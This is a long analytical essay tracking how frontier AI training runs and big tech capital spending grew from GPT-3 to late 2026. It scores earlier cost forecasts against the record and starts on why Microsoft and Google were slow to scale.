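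### Who caught up with GPT-3

Gopher has a similar history. DeepMind produced it around the end of 2020, about seven months after the GPT-3 paper, but did not publish it for another year. The production date is an estimate by Ben Cottier, who surveyed the models comparable to GPT-3 that existed by September 2022 and later led the study of training costs. He was 90% confident that Gopher was the first model to outperform GPT-3.

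Cottier counted 13 models comparable to GPT-3, most of which were not attempts to copy it. Organizations other than DeepMind had such models from May 2021, a year after GPT-3. Meta was the first to deliberately replicate GPT-3 and publish the result, releasing OPT-175B in May 2022, about 23 months after the original. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, also tried, but its largest model had 20 billion parameters and took 9.3 × 10²² FLOP to train, less than a third of the computation used for GPT-3. Cottier was 85% confident that no university, very small company, independent group or in-house government laboratory had built a comparable model alone. BLOOM, a model of similar size, was a collaboration between the startup Hugging Face and academics, and French state research agencies paid more than $3 million for the computing.

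The projects did not need many people. Cottier estimated that a core team of 25 worked on GPT-3 for about three months, while Meta's project took 11 people about two and a half months. He also thought skill could partly make up for a smaller budget. A group with $1 million for computing would have to run its chips at half their theoretical speed, own them, and spend no more on experiments than on the final run, which he thought only the best laboratories could do. With $10 million, four people with some experience of billion-parameter models might manage on rented chips, even if they used four-fifths of the computing for trial and error.

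Copying also got cheaper quickly. Cottier put Meta's final run at $1.7 million, a seventh of his $12 million estimate for GPT-3, mostly because Meta used A100s and OpenAI had used V100s. DeepMind's Chinchilla scaling laws, published in March 2022, made it cheaper again. On those laws a model with 15 billion parameters could match GPT-3's loss after reading 1.2 trillion tokens, which takes 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of the original. He put the price at about $0.3 million on a developer's own hardware or $1 million on rented chips. (His $49 million for GPT-3's total computing has not lasted well. The 2024 study that he led puts it at $4 million.)

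Jones had hoped for a profitable lead over rivals, while sceptics had expected a short one. GPT-3's lead was about seven months over the fastest competitor and a year over the next ones. A model of that size only became available to download two years after GPT-3.

### The runs, one by one

*Data on AI Models*, from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, is the main public record of how training runs grew after GPT-3. Epoch AI estimates the computing used to train thousands of models. The estimate is simple multiplication if the developer gives the number of parameters and tokens, but if it gives neither, Epoch AI looks for the number of chips and the length of the run.

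GPT-4 shows how the second method works. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained it on around 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can theoretically do 312 trillion operations a second, so running all of them at full speed for 95 days would give 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10²⁵, which implies that the chips ran at about a third of full speed.

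For some closed models, even the training chips are unknown. Epoch AI then estimates training compute from test scores, using the relation between scores and compute in models whose compute is public. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and by a factor of 4.6 for DeepSeek-v2.

The table below lists the largest runs, with a few others for comparison. "Rental" costs use public cloud prices, and "amortized" costs count the part of the hardware's value that the run used up. Most of the rental figures come from the AI Index, as reproduced in Voronoi's *The Training Costs of AI Models Over Time*.

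| Model | Developer | Date | FLOP | Multiple of GPT-3 | Cost of final run | Costing method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.14 × 10²³ | 1 | $4.3 million | Rental |
| Switch Transformer | Google | Jan 2021 | 8.2 × 10²² | 0.26 | No estimate | |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft, Nvidia | Oct 2021 | 8.6 × 10²³ | 2.7 | $6.4 million | Rental |
| Gopher | DeepMind | Dec 2021 | 5.0 × 10²³ | 1.6 | No estimate | |
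| PaLM | Google | Apr 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 8 | $12.4 million | Rental |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | Mar 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 67 | $40 million; $78 million | Amortized; rental |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | Dec 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 159 | $30 million; $191 million | Amortized; rental |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | Jul 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 121 | $170 million | Rental |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | Feb 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 204 | No estimate | |
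| Grok 3 | xAI | Feb 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 1,460 | No estimate | |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 480 | No estimate | |
| Grok 4 | xAI | Jul 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1,590 | $490 million | Both |

Some of these figures are more reliable than others. Epoch AI rates its estimates for Llama 3.1 and Grok 3 as high-precision, those for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra as low-precision, and the one for Claude Opus 4 as speculative. If the GPT-4 estimate is too low by a factor of 1.5, which the leaked data can't rule out, GPT-4 used more than 100 times as much computing as GPT-3. GPT-4.5's figure comes from test scores, and since many people found the model disappointing, it may well have used more computing than its scores suggest. Epoch AI based its Grok 4 figure on what is known about Grok 3 and on xAI's public statements, which it describes as often vague.

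In September 2026, Epoch AI still described Grok 4 as the largest known training run. It gave no figure for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or for the year's other closed flagships, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Their training runs may have been larger, but the developers don't disclose the size. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, a chapter of the 2026 AI Index, reports that OpenAI and others no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of the most resource-intensive systems. In 2025, Epoch AI was already unable to give figures for OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-4.1, or for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro and 2.5 Pro.

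### From chips to dollars

For their amortized costs, Cottier and colleagues assume that a chip loses value at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, so that it keeps about 72% of its value after one year and 20% after five. The cost of the run is then roughly

value per chip at the start × chip-years used × 0.32,

where 0.32 is 0.14 converted to natural logarithms. Electricity comes on top.

For GPT-4, the leaked figures lead close to their published answer:

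1. An A100 sold for $15,000. The rest of the server multiplies that by 1.66 and the network between servers by another 1.23, which makes about $30,600 per chip and $770 million for 25,000 chips. Cottier and colleagues give $800 million.
2. The run began about 21 months after buyers could get A100s, and each chip was by then worth about $17,400.
3. Running 25,000 chips for 95 days uses 6,500 chip-years. Multiplying 6,500 by $17,400 and by 0.32 gives $36 million, and electricity brings the total to about $40 million.

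The rental method multiplies chip-hours by an hourly price. GPT-4 used 57 million chip-hours by the same figures, so the AI Index's $78 million works out to about $1.37 an hour, compared with about 70 cents under the amortized method. The rental figure is about twice as high partly because a cloud price has to cover more than the chip's loss of value. Cottier and colleagues requested quotes from cloud companies and judged the discounted price for a three-year commitment closest to what a developer would pay, but developers that own their chips pay even less.

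The gap between the two methods can be much wider for models trained on Google's own chips, called TPUs. Gemini 1.0 Ultra cost $30 million on one method and $191 million on the other. Google doesn't sell TPUs, so outsiders don't know what one costs. Cottier and colleagues used about $5,200, the geometric mean of the estimated manufacturing cost of a recent version (about $2,200) and the price of an equivalent Nvidia chip (about $12,100). They think their amortized costs for models trained on TPUs could be off by a factor of five.

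Two models have known training costs, and the amortized estimate was too low for both. BLOOM's final run cost about $1.2 million, judging by its share of the project's energy, while the estimates were under $1 million amortized and $2 million at rental prices. Meta paid just under $2 million for OPT-175B, while the estimates were $0.7 million amortized and $1.5 million at rental prices. The amortized method also leaves out data-center buildings and the cost of acquiring training data. The true cost of GPT-4's final run may therefore be closer to the rental estimate of $78 million than to the amortized estimate of $40 million.

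Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 took 246 million hours on H100s, Nvidia's successor to the A100. At about $2 an hour, that comes to $490 million, and adding up depreciation and electricity instead gives the same figure. Grok 3 has no published cost, but scaling Grok 4's cost by FLOP gives roughly $450 million.

Jones used another method, writing off the chips alone over one year, which puts GPT-4's cost at about $98 million. But he was arguing about whether companies could find the money, and the purchase price matters more for that question. Somebody had to buy $800 million of hardware before GPT-4's training could start. That is close to the $1 billion Jones thought a company could spend right away, though the hardware remained useful afterwards.

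Final training runs also made up a smaller share of development spending after GPT-3. Cottier and colleagues put the hardware cost of GPT-4's development at $90 million, a little over twice the cost of its final run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final runs of released models. They found that final runs took 23% of research compute at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies whose stock-market filings gave the totals. Gwern had said GPT-3's final run took something like 90% of its computing, so a forecast of final-run costs would have covered most of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2020 but only about a tenth of it in 2024.

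### Three rates of growth

Jones's forecast required growth of about 21-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes 2.9 years. Cottier and colleagues estimate that training cost has grown even more slowly, at 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with an interval of 2.0 to 2.9, so a hundredfold increase takes 5.3 years. Their estimates based on rental prices give almost the same growth, 2.5-fold a year, which suggests the growth rate is better established than the cost of any one model.

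The runs in the table fit these rates fairly well. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, released three and a half years after the GPT-3 paper, was the first with estimated training compute more than 100 times GPT-3's. xAI released Grok 4 a little over five years after the paper, at a cost of $490 million, 113 times GPT-3's rental cost. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the compute used in the largest public run grew about 4.2-fold a year, a bit below Epoch AI's trend, partly because GPT-3 was unusually large for its time.

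Compute grew twice as fast as cost because each dollar bought more of it. At rental prices, a dollar bought about 14 times as much computing for Grok 4 as for GPT-3, a 1.7-fold increase each year. Steady improvement in chips explains only part of this. Cottier and colleagues use an improvement rate of about 38% a year for 32-bit arithmetic, and say that one-off gains from lower-precision formats would raise it. The rest of the growth in compute came from spending more on larger clusters and longer runs. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the scaling since 2018 to longer training, and expects runs to stop getting longer around 2027, when they reach nine months and waiting longer no longer makes economic sense.

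Even the fivefold rate is hard to sustain. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that releasing a model 100 times larger every two years would require tenfold growth in computing capacity each year, which he called unrealistic. A hundredfold step every three years might be feasible, but it would still require about fivefold growth a year. Jones's rate is twice the one You called unrealistic. But the starting point was much lower in 2020, when a run 100 times the size of GPT-3 would have used less than half of Nvidia's data-center sales for one quarter. By contrast, You was discussing companies that already had hundreds of thousands of chips and needed many of them to serve customers.

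A yearly growth rate also hides how uneven the growth was. This table takes the largest public run at the end of each year.

| End of | Largest public run | Multiple of GPT-3 | Growth over the year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 1 | |
| 2021 | Megatron-Turing NLG | 2.7 | 2.7-fold |
| 2022 | PaLM | 8 | 2.9-fold |
| 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 159 | 20-fold |
| 2024 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 159 | None |
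| 2025 | Grok 4 | 1,590 | 10-fold |
| September 2026 | Grok 4 | 1,590 | None |

On a logarithmic scale, 72% of the growth came in 2023 and 2025. The dates of these jumps partly depend on when models were published. OpenAI had finished GPT-4 in 2022, and counting it in that year would still leave a large jump, but in 2022 instead of 2023.

The last row is the hardest to interpret. At fivefold growth from Grok 4, the largest run of September 2026 would have been about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Either no company trained such a model, or one did and did not disclose its size. Some evidence points to a real pause. Epoch AI's researchers think GPT-5, released in summer 2025, took less computing than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had found that it could improve a smaller model more cheaply with further training on reasoning problems. They also say market pressure left no time to apply the same methods at a larger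 scale. You did not expect a run of 10²⁷ FLOP on text alone before 2027.

### Scoring the forecasts

The forecasts from 2018 to 2020 can be compared at the end of 2021. The most expensive public training run at that point was Megatron-Turing NLG, which cost about $6.4 million.

| Forecast | Largest run expected by the end of 2021 | Multiple of the actual cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carey, extending OpenAI's trend | $3 billion to $12 billion | 470 to 1,900 |
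| Jones | $500 million | 78 |
| Cotra | $80 million | 12 |
| Gwern | Little change at most companies | No figure |

Every numerical forecast was too high. Gwern gave no number, but he correctly predicted that GPT-3 would not immediately set off an arms race. He was wrong that DeepMind would stick to its own approach for another decade or two, since it was within months of finishing Gopher when he wrote this.

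Jones's forecast was wrong about timing but more accurate about what the companies eventually did. Google and Meta, the two companies he had named, ran projects 100 times the size of GPT-3, Google about 40 months after his post and Meta after 48. He had also expected the whole range of 100 to 1,000 times to be affordable, and xAI passed 1,000 in February 2025. His cost estimates were too high because chips improved while the companies waited. He estimated $500 million for a run 100 times the size of GPT-3, but the first run to cost about that much was nearly 1,600 times the size. No public estimate for a final training run has yet reached $1 billion, which he called entirely plausible in 2020.

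Gwern did worse with his May 2022 forecast that spending would be modest and $10 million runs ordinary through 2024. OpenAI was probably already training GPT-4 at four to eight times that price, and Gemini 1.0 Ultra cost an estimated 19 times as much as a $10 million run, at rental prices. Runs of $10 million did become ordinary, but the leading companies spent far more than he expected. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) counted five models above 10²³ FLOP by 2020, 32 by 2022 and 127 by 2024. In 2024, developers announced about two models a month above 10²⁵ FLOP, a scale that costs tens of millions of dollars.

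Cotra's forecast was the closest for the later years. She expected the first $1 billion run in 2025, and the largest public run of that year cost about half as much. But she came this close only because two errors nearly cancelled. Her figure for 2021 was 12 times too high, and spending then grew about 77-fold between late 2021 and mid-2025, while she expected it to grow about 12-fold from the end of 2021 to 2025. Carey's extension of the old trend failed almost immediately, as he had warned it might.

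Christiano, who expected gradual progress, argued that somebody always tries the smaller step first. This held for the industry as a whole but not within individual companies. Megatron-Turing NLG and PaLM came between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and no new record was more than about nine times the previous one. But GPT-4's training run was 67 times the size of GPT-3's, and according to Tom's Hardware, the AI Index found that OpenAI, Meta and Google spent on average 28 times as much on their latest flagship models as on the ones before, with Meta going from $3 million to $170 million.

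Revenue from the smaller runs was also supposed to fund the larger ones. PaLM's cannot have funded GPT-4, since OpenAI's run began about a month after Google published PaLM. OpenAI could cite its sales of GPT-3 and Microsoft's 2019 investment.

He also thought that most growth comes in years when the total less than triples. The record supports Jones on this point. At rental prices, the cost of the largest public run rose 15-fold in 2023, which accounts for more than half of its growth on a logarithmic scale between GPT-3 and Grok 4. However, Jones was wrong about the timing, and the increase was several times smaller than the hundredfold jump he expected.

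Some industry forecasts were also too high. In April 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year. At OpenAI, at least, the final runs for all the models released that year together cost about half that. Cottier and colleagues extrapolated that the first publicly announced $1 billion run would come at the start of 2027. Starting the same trend from Grok 4 instead of GPT-4 moves the date to about May 2026, but no public estimate of such a run had appeared by the end of that month.

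## How company AI budgets grew, and the turn to fears of overspending

By the autumn of 2026, no public estimate had put the cost of a single training run as high as $1 billion, but Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion on computing every quarter. The cost of the largest known run grew about a hundredfold from GPT-3 to Grok 4, an increase of less than half a billion dollars. The combined yearly capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta grew only seven- or eightfold from 2020 to 2026, but that was an increase of more than $600 billion. Jones's argument was about the size of company budgets, so these totals are a better test of it than the cost of any one run.

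### Capital expenditure from 2020 to 2026

The four companies' combined capital expenditure in 2020 was $94.2 billion, according to Voronoi. This probably leaves out some equipment acquired through finance leases, in which a company borrows to obtain servers and repays the debt over their useful life. Voronoi's figure for 2024 is 11% lower than the figure in Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, which includes such leases. If the gap was the same in 2020, the total would be about $105 billion.

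The table uses the broader measure, in billions of dollars.

| Company | 2023 | 2025 | July–September 2026 | All of 2026, as planned in October |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 27 (cloud business only) | 134.7 | 78.7 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 32 | 91.5 | 51.4 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 41 | 118 | 45.2 | 170 |
| Meta | 28 | 72.2 | 34.9 | 135–145 |
| All four | | 416 | 210 | 720–740 |

The 2023 figures are calculated backwards from the growth rates that Platformonomics gives for 2024 and 2025. For Amazon, these rates give only a rough figure for its cloud business, AWS, not a company total. Most of the 2026 figures come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally by Charles Fitzgerald, who runs Platformonomics. Microsoft's quarterly figure is from ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*, an Israeli report on the companies' results.

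AWS, Google and Meta did not make large increases in capital expenditure until 2024 and 2025, four to five years after the GPT-3 paper. In 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared, AWS and Meta cut theirs. Google's had been flat or falling for a few years, and its construction did not speed up noticeably until more than a year after ChatGPT. Of the four companies, only Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, moved quickly, increasing its spending by 45% in 2023.

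Plans for 2026 then grew from about $640 billion in January, based on the four companies' guidance and Fitzgerald's estimate for Microsoft. After first-quarter earnings, Tom's Hardware reported a count of about $725 billion. Alphabet first planned to spend $175 billion to $185 billion, according to its *2025 Q4 Earnings Transcript*, and later added $20 billion to both ends of that range. Microsoft made the only cut, of $5 billion in October, because outside suppliers were late in delivering data-center capacity. In the third quarter alone, the four companies spent more than twice what they had spent in all of 2020.

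Epoch AI uses a slightly different measure and adds a fifth company, Oracle. In *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release*, it finds that the five companies' spending grew by about 70% a year after March 2023 and came close to $500 billion in 2025. The trend has been steady. In February 2026 Epoch AI projected $155.1 billion for the first quarter, and the companies spent $156.1 billion, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

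At 70% a year, spending doubles every 16 months. That is far short of tripling each year, so by Christiano's test these budgets grew gradually, even though the largest training runs grew in jumps. Jones had expected the people in charge to raise one project's budget straight to $1 billion. Company-wide spending rose much more slowly than that, but to a higher level than he imagined.

### How much of it goes to AI

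None of the four companies reports its AI spending separately. Amazon comes closest because it reports capital expenditure for AWS, which made up 72% of its total in 2025 and 65% in the third quarter of 2026. But AWS also runs ordinary websites and databases. The rest of Amazon's capital expenditure went on things like warehouses, trucks and satellites. Alphabet said the vast majority of its third-quarter spending went on technical infrastructure, about 65% of it on servers and networking equipment and 35% on data centers. The same infrastructure serves Search, YouTube, outside cloud customers and Google's own models.

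Epoch AI found from Microsoft's filings that the company added $68 billion of physical assets in the second half of 2025, beyond replacements for retired equipment. Computers and networking made up 57% of the increase and buildings 39%. In the quarter to June 2026, about two-thirds of Microsoft's $41 billion in capital spending went to short-lived assets, mainly processors and GPUs, BTW Media reported. These shares don't directly measure AI spending, because some of the servers do other work and many of the buildings house AI chips.

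Only outside estimates exist for total AI spending. *Hyperscaler capex &gt; $600 bn in 2026* (2025), a post on the IEEE Communications Society's blog, put the share of capital spending tied to AI at roughly 75% for the four companies and Oracle. Applying that share to the four companies' plans for 2026 gives about $550 billion. Even if the true share were only half, their AI spending would be more than three times everything they spent on long-lived assets in 2020.

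### Why final runs understate the increase

Most of this hardware never takes part in a final training run. Some of it serves customers, and much of the rest goes to research compute, which includes experiments, synthetic training data and models that no one releases. OpenAI's 2024 accounts are the best-documented case, and Epoch AI reconstructed them from financial documents that OpenAI showed investors in September of that year:

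- OpenAI expected to spend $3 billion on computing to train models.
- It booked another $1 billion for research computing, as one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so that OpenAI had actually spent $2 billion.
- Running its models for customers cost $1.8 billion, which Epoch AI left out of the research total.

That is where the $5 billion of research compute comes from. The final training runs of released models took 9.6% of it, and the largest of those runs was GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI assumed that it used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 an hour each. The middle of those ranges gives about $390 million, or roughly four-fifths of the total for final runs.

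The estimate depends on several guesses. The documents contained projections for the last quarter of 2024. If OpenAI spread its research computing over three years, the total would be $6 billion and the final runs' share 8%. The 10% is also a share of spending, and Denain and Wu point out that experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably did more than 10% of the computation.

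AI companies' spending on computing has grown quickly since 2024. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's spending has grown faster, about fourfold a year. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, its computing bill for all of 2023 was $433 million, less than the cost of Grok 4's final training run. In the third quarter of 2026 the bill was almost $10 billion, a rate of about $40 billion a year.

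These totals include the cost of serving customers, which has grown along with revenue. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on serving customers in 2025, so 60% went to research. The split for 2026 is unknown. But even if OpenAI used only a third of its $50 billion for research, and a tenth of that for final runs, those runs would cost about $1.7 billion in total. If one model accounted for most of that, as GPT-4.5 did for final-run spending in 2024, a run costing more than $1 billion has probably already happened without anyone publishing an estimate.

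### Jones's ratio in 2026

In 2020, Jones compared GPT-3's $5 million cost with budgets that included $60 billion a year of capital spending by Google, Amazon and Microsoft. The table repeats the comparison for the same three companies, using only capital spending and taking Grok 4 as the largest known training run.

| | 2020 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capital budgets of the three companies | $60 billion | About $590 billion |
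| Largest known run | $5 million (0.008%) | $490 million (0.08%) |
| A run 100 times larger | $500 million (0.8%) | $49 billion (8%) |

Adding research budgets to capital spending lowers the 2026 shares, perhaps by almost half. Meta (2026) reported $57.4 billion of research and development and $72.2 billion of capital expenditure for 2025. The total of about $130 billion is more than Jones had counted for three companies combined. If the other companies' ratio of research to capital spending in 2026 matches Meta's in 2025, the 8% falls to a little under 5%. The 2020 equivalent, measured against Jones's full $100 billion, was 0.5%.

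Either way, a hundredfold increase takes roughly ten times as large a share of the budget as it did when Jones wrote, so a tenfold increase now takes about the share that a hundredfold one did then. About one of the two or three orders of magnitude in Jones's overhang had disappeared by 2026.

However, the three companies would not share the cost. A $49 billion training run would take 22% of Amazon's 2026 capital budget, 25% of Alphabet's and 29% of Microsoft's. It would need about 3.7 million H100s for nine months, the length at which Epoch AI expects runs to stop getting longer. It would cost nearly as much as OpenAI's entire computing budget for 2026, and more than Anthropic's at its third-quarter rate.

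A tenfold increase looks much easier. It would cost about $5 billion, a tenth of OpenAI's 2026 computing budget, and a company could free up the compute by moving chips from experiments to the final run. Epoch AI argued that training could start scaling quickly again because final runs had become so small relative to the available compute. But a company that wanted to keep final runs at a tenth of research compute would need $50 billion of research compute for the same run, so the room left for scaling depends partly on how much experimentation a developer is willing to give up.

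The ratios also leave out where the money comes from. In 2020 the companies could have paid for Jones's project from cash they were not using. By late 2026 their spending had caught up with their income. Epoch AI found that the five companies' capital expenditure was growing about 70% a year while the cash their businesses generate was growing 23%, and estimated that the two would cross around the third quarter of 2026. In that quarter, free cash flow (operating cash minus capital expenditure) was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Over the preceding twelve months the four companies still had $62 billion in free cash flow, 70% less than a year earlier.

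Alphabet and Meta crossed sooner than the trend suggested. Epoch AI had expected Alphabet to cross in early 2027 and Meta in late 2027. One-off costs were part of the reason. Alphabet had paid a European fine and bought inventory for sales of its TPU chips, and Meta had paid billions in legal settlements. Meta's shortfall of $2.1 billion was its first in more than ten years.

The companies have turned to outside money. Alphabet issued $28.7 billion of debt and sold $12.4 billion of new shares in the third quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026). Portfolio's *Óriási bejelentést tett a Meta* (2026) reported that Meta offered about $35 billion of ordinary and preferred shares in October and planned to sell up to $60 billion more. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded from Anthropic's building plans that financing was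 unlikely to be the immediate limit. But Jones's argument relied on the companies spending their own money, and in 2026 a training run a hundred times larger would have needed investors' approval as well as managers'.

### From underinvestment to overinvestment

In July 2024 Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told investors that the risk of underinvesting in AI was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting. Jones had made a similar argument four years earlier, and Gwern had thought Pichai's company the least likely to believe it. Mark Zuckerberg went further in September 2025. He accepted that Meta might misspend a couple of hundred billion dollars, but thought that being too slow would be worse.

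By then, critics were asking whether companies were spending too much on AI, the reverse of Jones's question. In 2024 Jim Covello, who led stock research at Goldman Sachs, asked what trillion-dollar problem AI would solve to justify the expense. David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, took Nvidia's yearly sales, doubled them to cover the rest of the data center, and doubled them again to leave the chips' users a profit. He concluded that AI had to bring in $600 billion in revenue to pay for a year's chips, far more than it earned. His calculation does not include a deadline for that revenue, and since the chips last for several years, the amount needed each year is lower.

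Fitzgerald's doubts are mainly about Meta. Amazon, Microsoft and Google can rent their data centers to cloud customers, but Meta has no such business, and he asks whether better advertising can justify hundreds of billions of dollars. An analyst at the research firm RedMonk similarly questioned where, when and how the returns would arrive.

According to S&P Global (2026), an investment boom becomes an overshoot when the return on the next investment no longer exceeds the cost of financing it. By this definition, one company can be overinvesting while another is not.

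Alphabet's figures allow a rough check of the return on this spending. The company writes servers off over about six years and data centers over seven to 40. If 65% of a $200 billion budget goes on servers and the rest on data centers that last 25 years on average, the 2026 spending adds about $25 billion a year in depreciation. Google Cloud's operating income in the third quarter was $7.5 billion higher than a year earlier, or $30 billion at a yearly rate. Its revenue rose 103% to $30.7 billion. That looks like a reasonable return, although the income came mostly from equipment bought earlier, and the next round of spending will need another increase of similar size. Investors were less impressed by the quarter as a whole, and Alphabet's shares fell about 11% after the results.

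Meta's spending is harder to defend than that of Google, which has already earned income from its cloud business. Meta (2026) reported that in the third quarter of 2026 its revenue grew 26% and its costs 68%, so its operating margin fell from 40% to 20%. The settlements account for some of the fall. Zuckerberg said that the investments were "paying off", and the company forecast that its AI model Muse would become more than ten times cheaper to run within a year.

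The best evidence against a general glut is that computing was scarce. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to generate tokens was growing three- to fourfold a year and demand about tenfold, though they warned that the two are hard to compare. The Dwarkesh Podcast reported that GPU rental prices on the open market had risen 40% since February. It also cited a deal in which Google would pay SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 GPUs, or about $11 per chip per hour, twice the market rate. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) noted that record spending still did not provide enough computing to meet demand, partly because some of the money went towards capacity that would open later.

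A shortage can end, though, and much of the demand comes from AI developers that spend more than they earn. OpenAI, which relies on cloud companies for its computing, planned to spend $50 billion on it in 2026. That exceeded its annualized revenue, which was just over $40 billion in August according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). If investors stopped covering the difference, cloud companies would lose part of their growth. Suppliers have also begun to finance their customers. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom indicated that they would buy up to $5 billion of Meta's new shares, and Meta will spend some of the proceeds on chips.

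The spending is large but not unprecedented compared with earlier booms. Understanding AI (2025) calculated that technology companies' capital expenditure in the second quarter of 2025, $97 billion, was 1.28% of American GDP. The $210 billion spent in the third quarter of 2026 would be about 2.8% of GDP at its second-quarter 2025 level, although perhaps a quarter or more of that money went abroad. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimated that railroad building reached about 6% of GDP in the 1880s.

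Forecasts for 2027 are even higher. Bank of America estimates spending of up to $1.16 trillion, with outflows exceeding inflows by about $163 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said his company would spend "meaningfully more" in 2027 and could fund it.

In late 2024 Microsoft slowed construction, gave up leases on gigawatts of data centers and told investors that its spending would grow more slowly, then reversed that guidance a quarter later. A similar retreat would now be harder for Alphabet and Meta because of their purchase commitments. At the end of September 2026 Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, more than four years of capital expenditure at that year's rate, and Meta to about $825 billion.

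## Why Google and Microsoft did not scale sooner

By late 2026 Alphabet was spending $1 billion on long-lived assets about every two days. In 2020 Jones thought the company could spend $1 billion on a single model, and he and Gwern could only guess why it had not. Two lawsuits have since made some of Microsoft's internal emails public, and people who worked on Google's language models have described what happened there.

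The delay has four possible explanations, and each would leave different traces:

- If managers did not believe in scaling, they would turn down requests for large models because they expected little from them.
- If internal organisation was the obstacle, some staff would want a large model and fail to get the chips for it.
- If the company feared for its reputation or its search business, it would train good models and keep them from the public.
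- If the limit was technical skill or chip supply, the company would try to train large models and struggle, or wait for hardware.

The evidence on Microsoft is better than the evidence on Google because it includes emails that Microsoft's executives wrote to each other at the time. Most of what outsiders know about Google comes from later interviews and from press reports that rely on unnamed staff.

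### Microsoft turns OpenAI down

The emails come mainly from *Musk v. OpenAI*, in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused the company of abandoning its nonprofit mission. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, read more than 200 of the documents and warned that they are a partial record, selected to support Musk's claims. He lost the case in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the emails are useful regardless of the merits of his claims.

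In 2016 Microsoft won OpenAI's business from Amazon by selling it about $60 million of cloud computing for $10 million. A year later OpenAI wanted far more, to train a program that could beat professional teams at the video game Dota 2. Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026) quotes Altman's request to Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, for computing worth about $300 million at list prices. Altman added that OpenAI could pay for only some of it. At $5 million per training run, $300 million would have paid to train GPT-3 60 times.

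Jason Zander, one of Microsoft's cloud executives, replied that the cost made the deal "a non-starter". Microsoft passed, and OpenAI took the Dota project to Google. The $300 million was less than 1% of the $40 billion a year that Jones attributed to Microsoft, and Microsoft's own cost would have been lower than its list price. But Zander was considering the cloud business's finances, and he wrote that he would not "take a complete bath" for the publicity. Jones compares a project's cost with the whole company's budget, but the executives who judge the project are responsible for a much smaller budget.

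Microsoft had objections to a larger OpenAI deal besides its cost, and by January 2018 its managers could not find anyone inside the company willing to sponsor one. Harry Shum, who led AI research, had visited OpenAI and seen no immediate breakthrough. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft as a supplier of interchangeable GPUs. Nadella could not tell what research OpenAI was doing or how it would help Microsoft, although he thought it was pushing AI harder than anyone at Microsoft or among its customers. PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now* quotes another objection, that Microsoft did not want to support "machines beating humans". The main argument for continuing was that OpenAI might otherwise go to Amazon and criticise Microsoft's cloud on the way out, which worried both Zander and Scott.

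In these emails, Microsoft executives doubted OpenAI and a program that learned a game by trial and error. Nobody had asked Microsoft to pay for a large language model, so the emails can't show what its executives would have thought of one.

### Kevin Scott's email

Seventeen months later Scott had changed his mind. On 12 June 2019 he emailed Nadella and Microsoft's co-founder, Bill Gates, about what OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain were doing. The email became public through the US government's antitrust case against Google (Fortune, 2024). Redactions cover most of its four pages, but the exhibit, *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), still contains the best evidence on why Microsoft did not build its own GPT-3.

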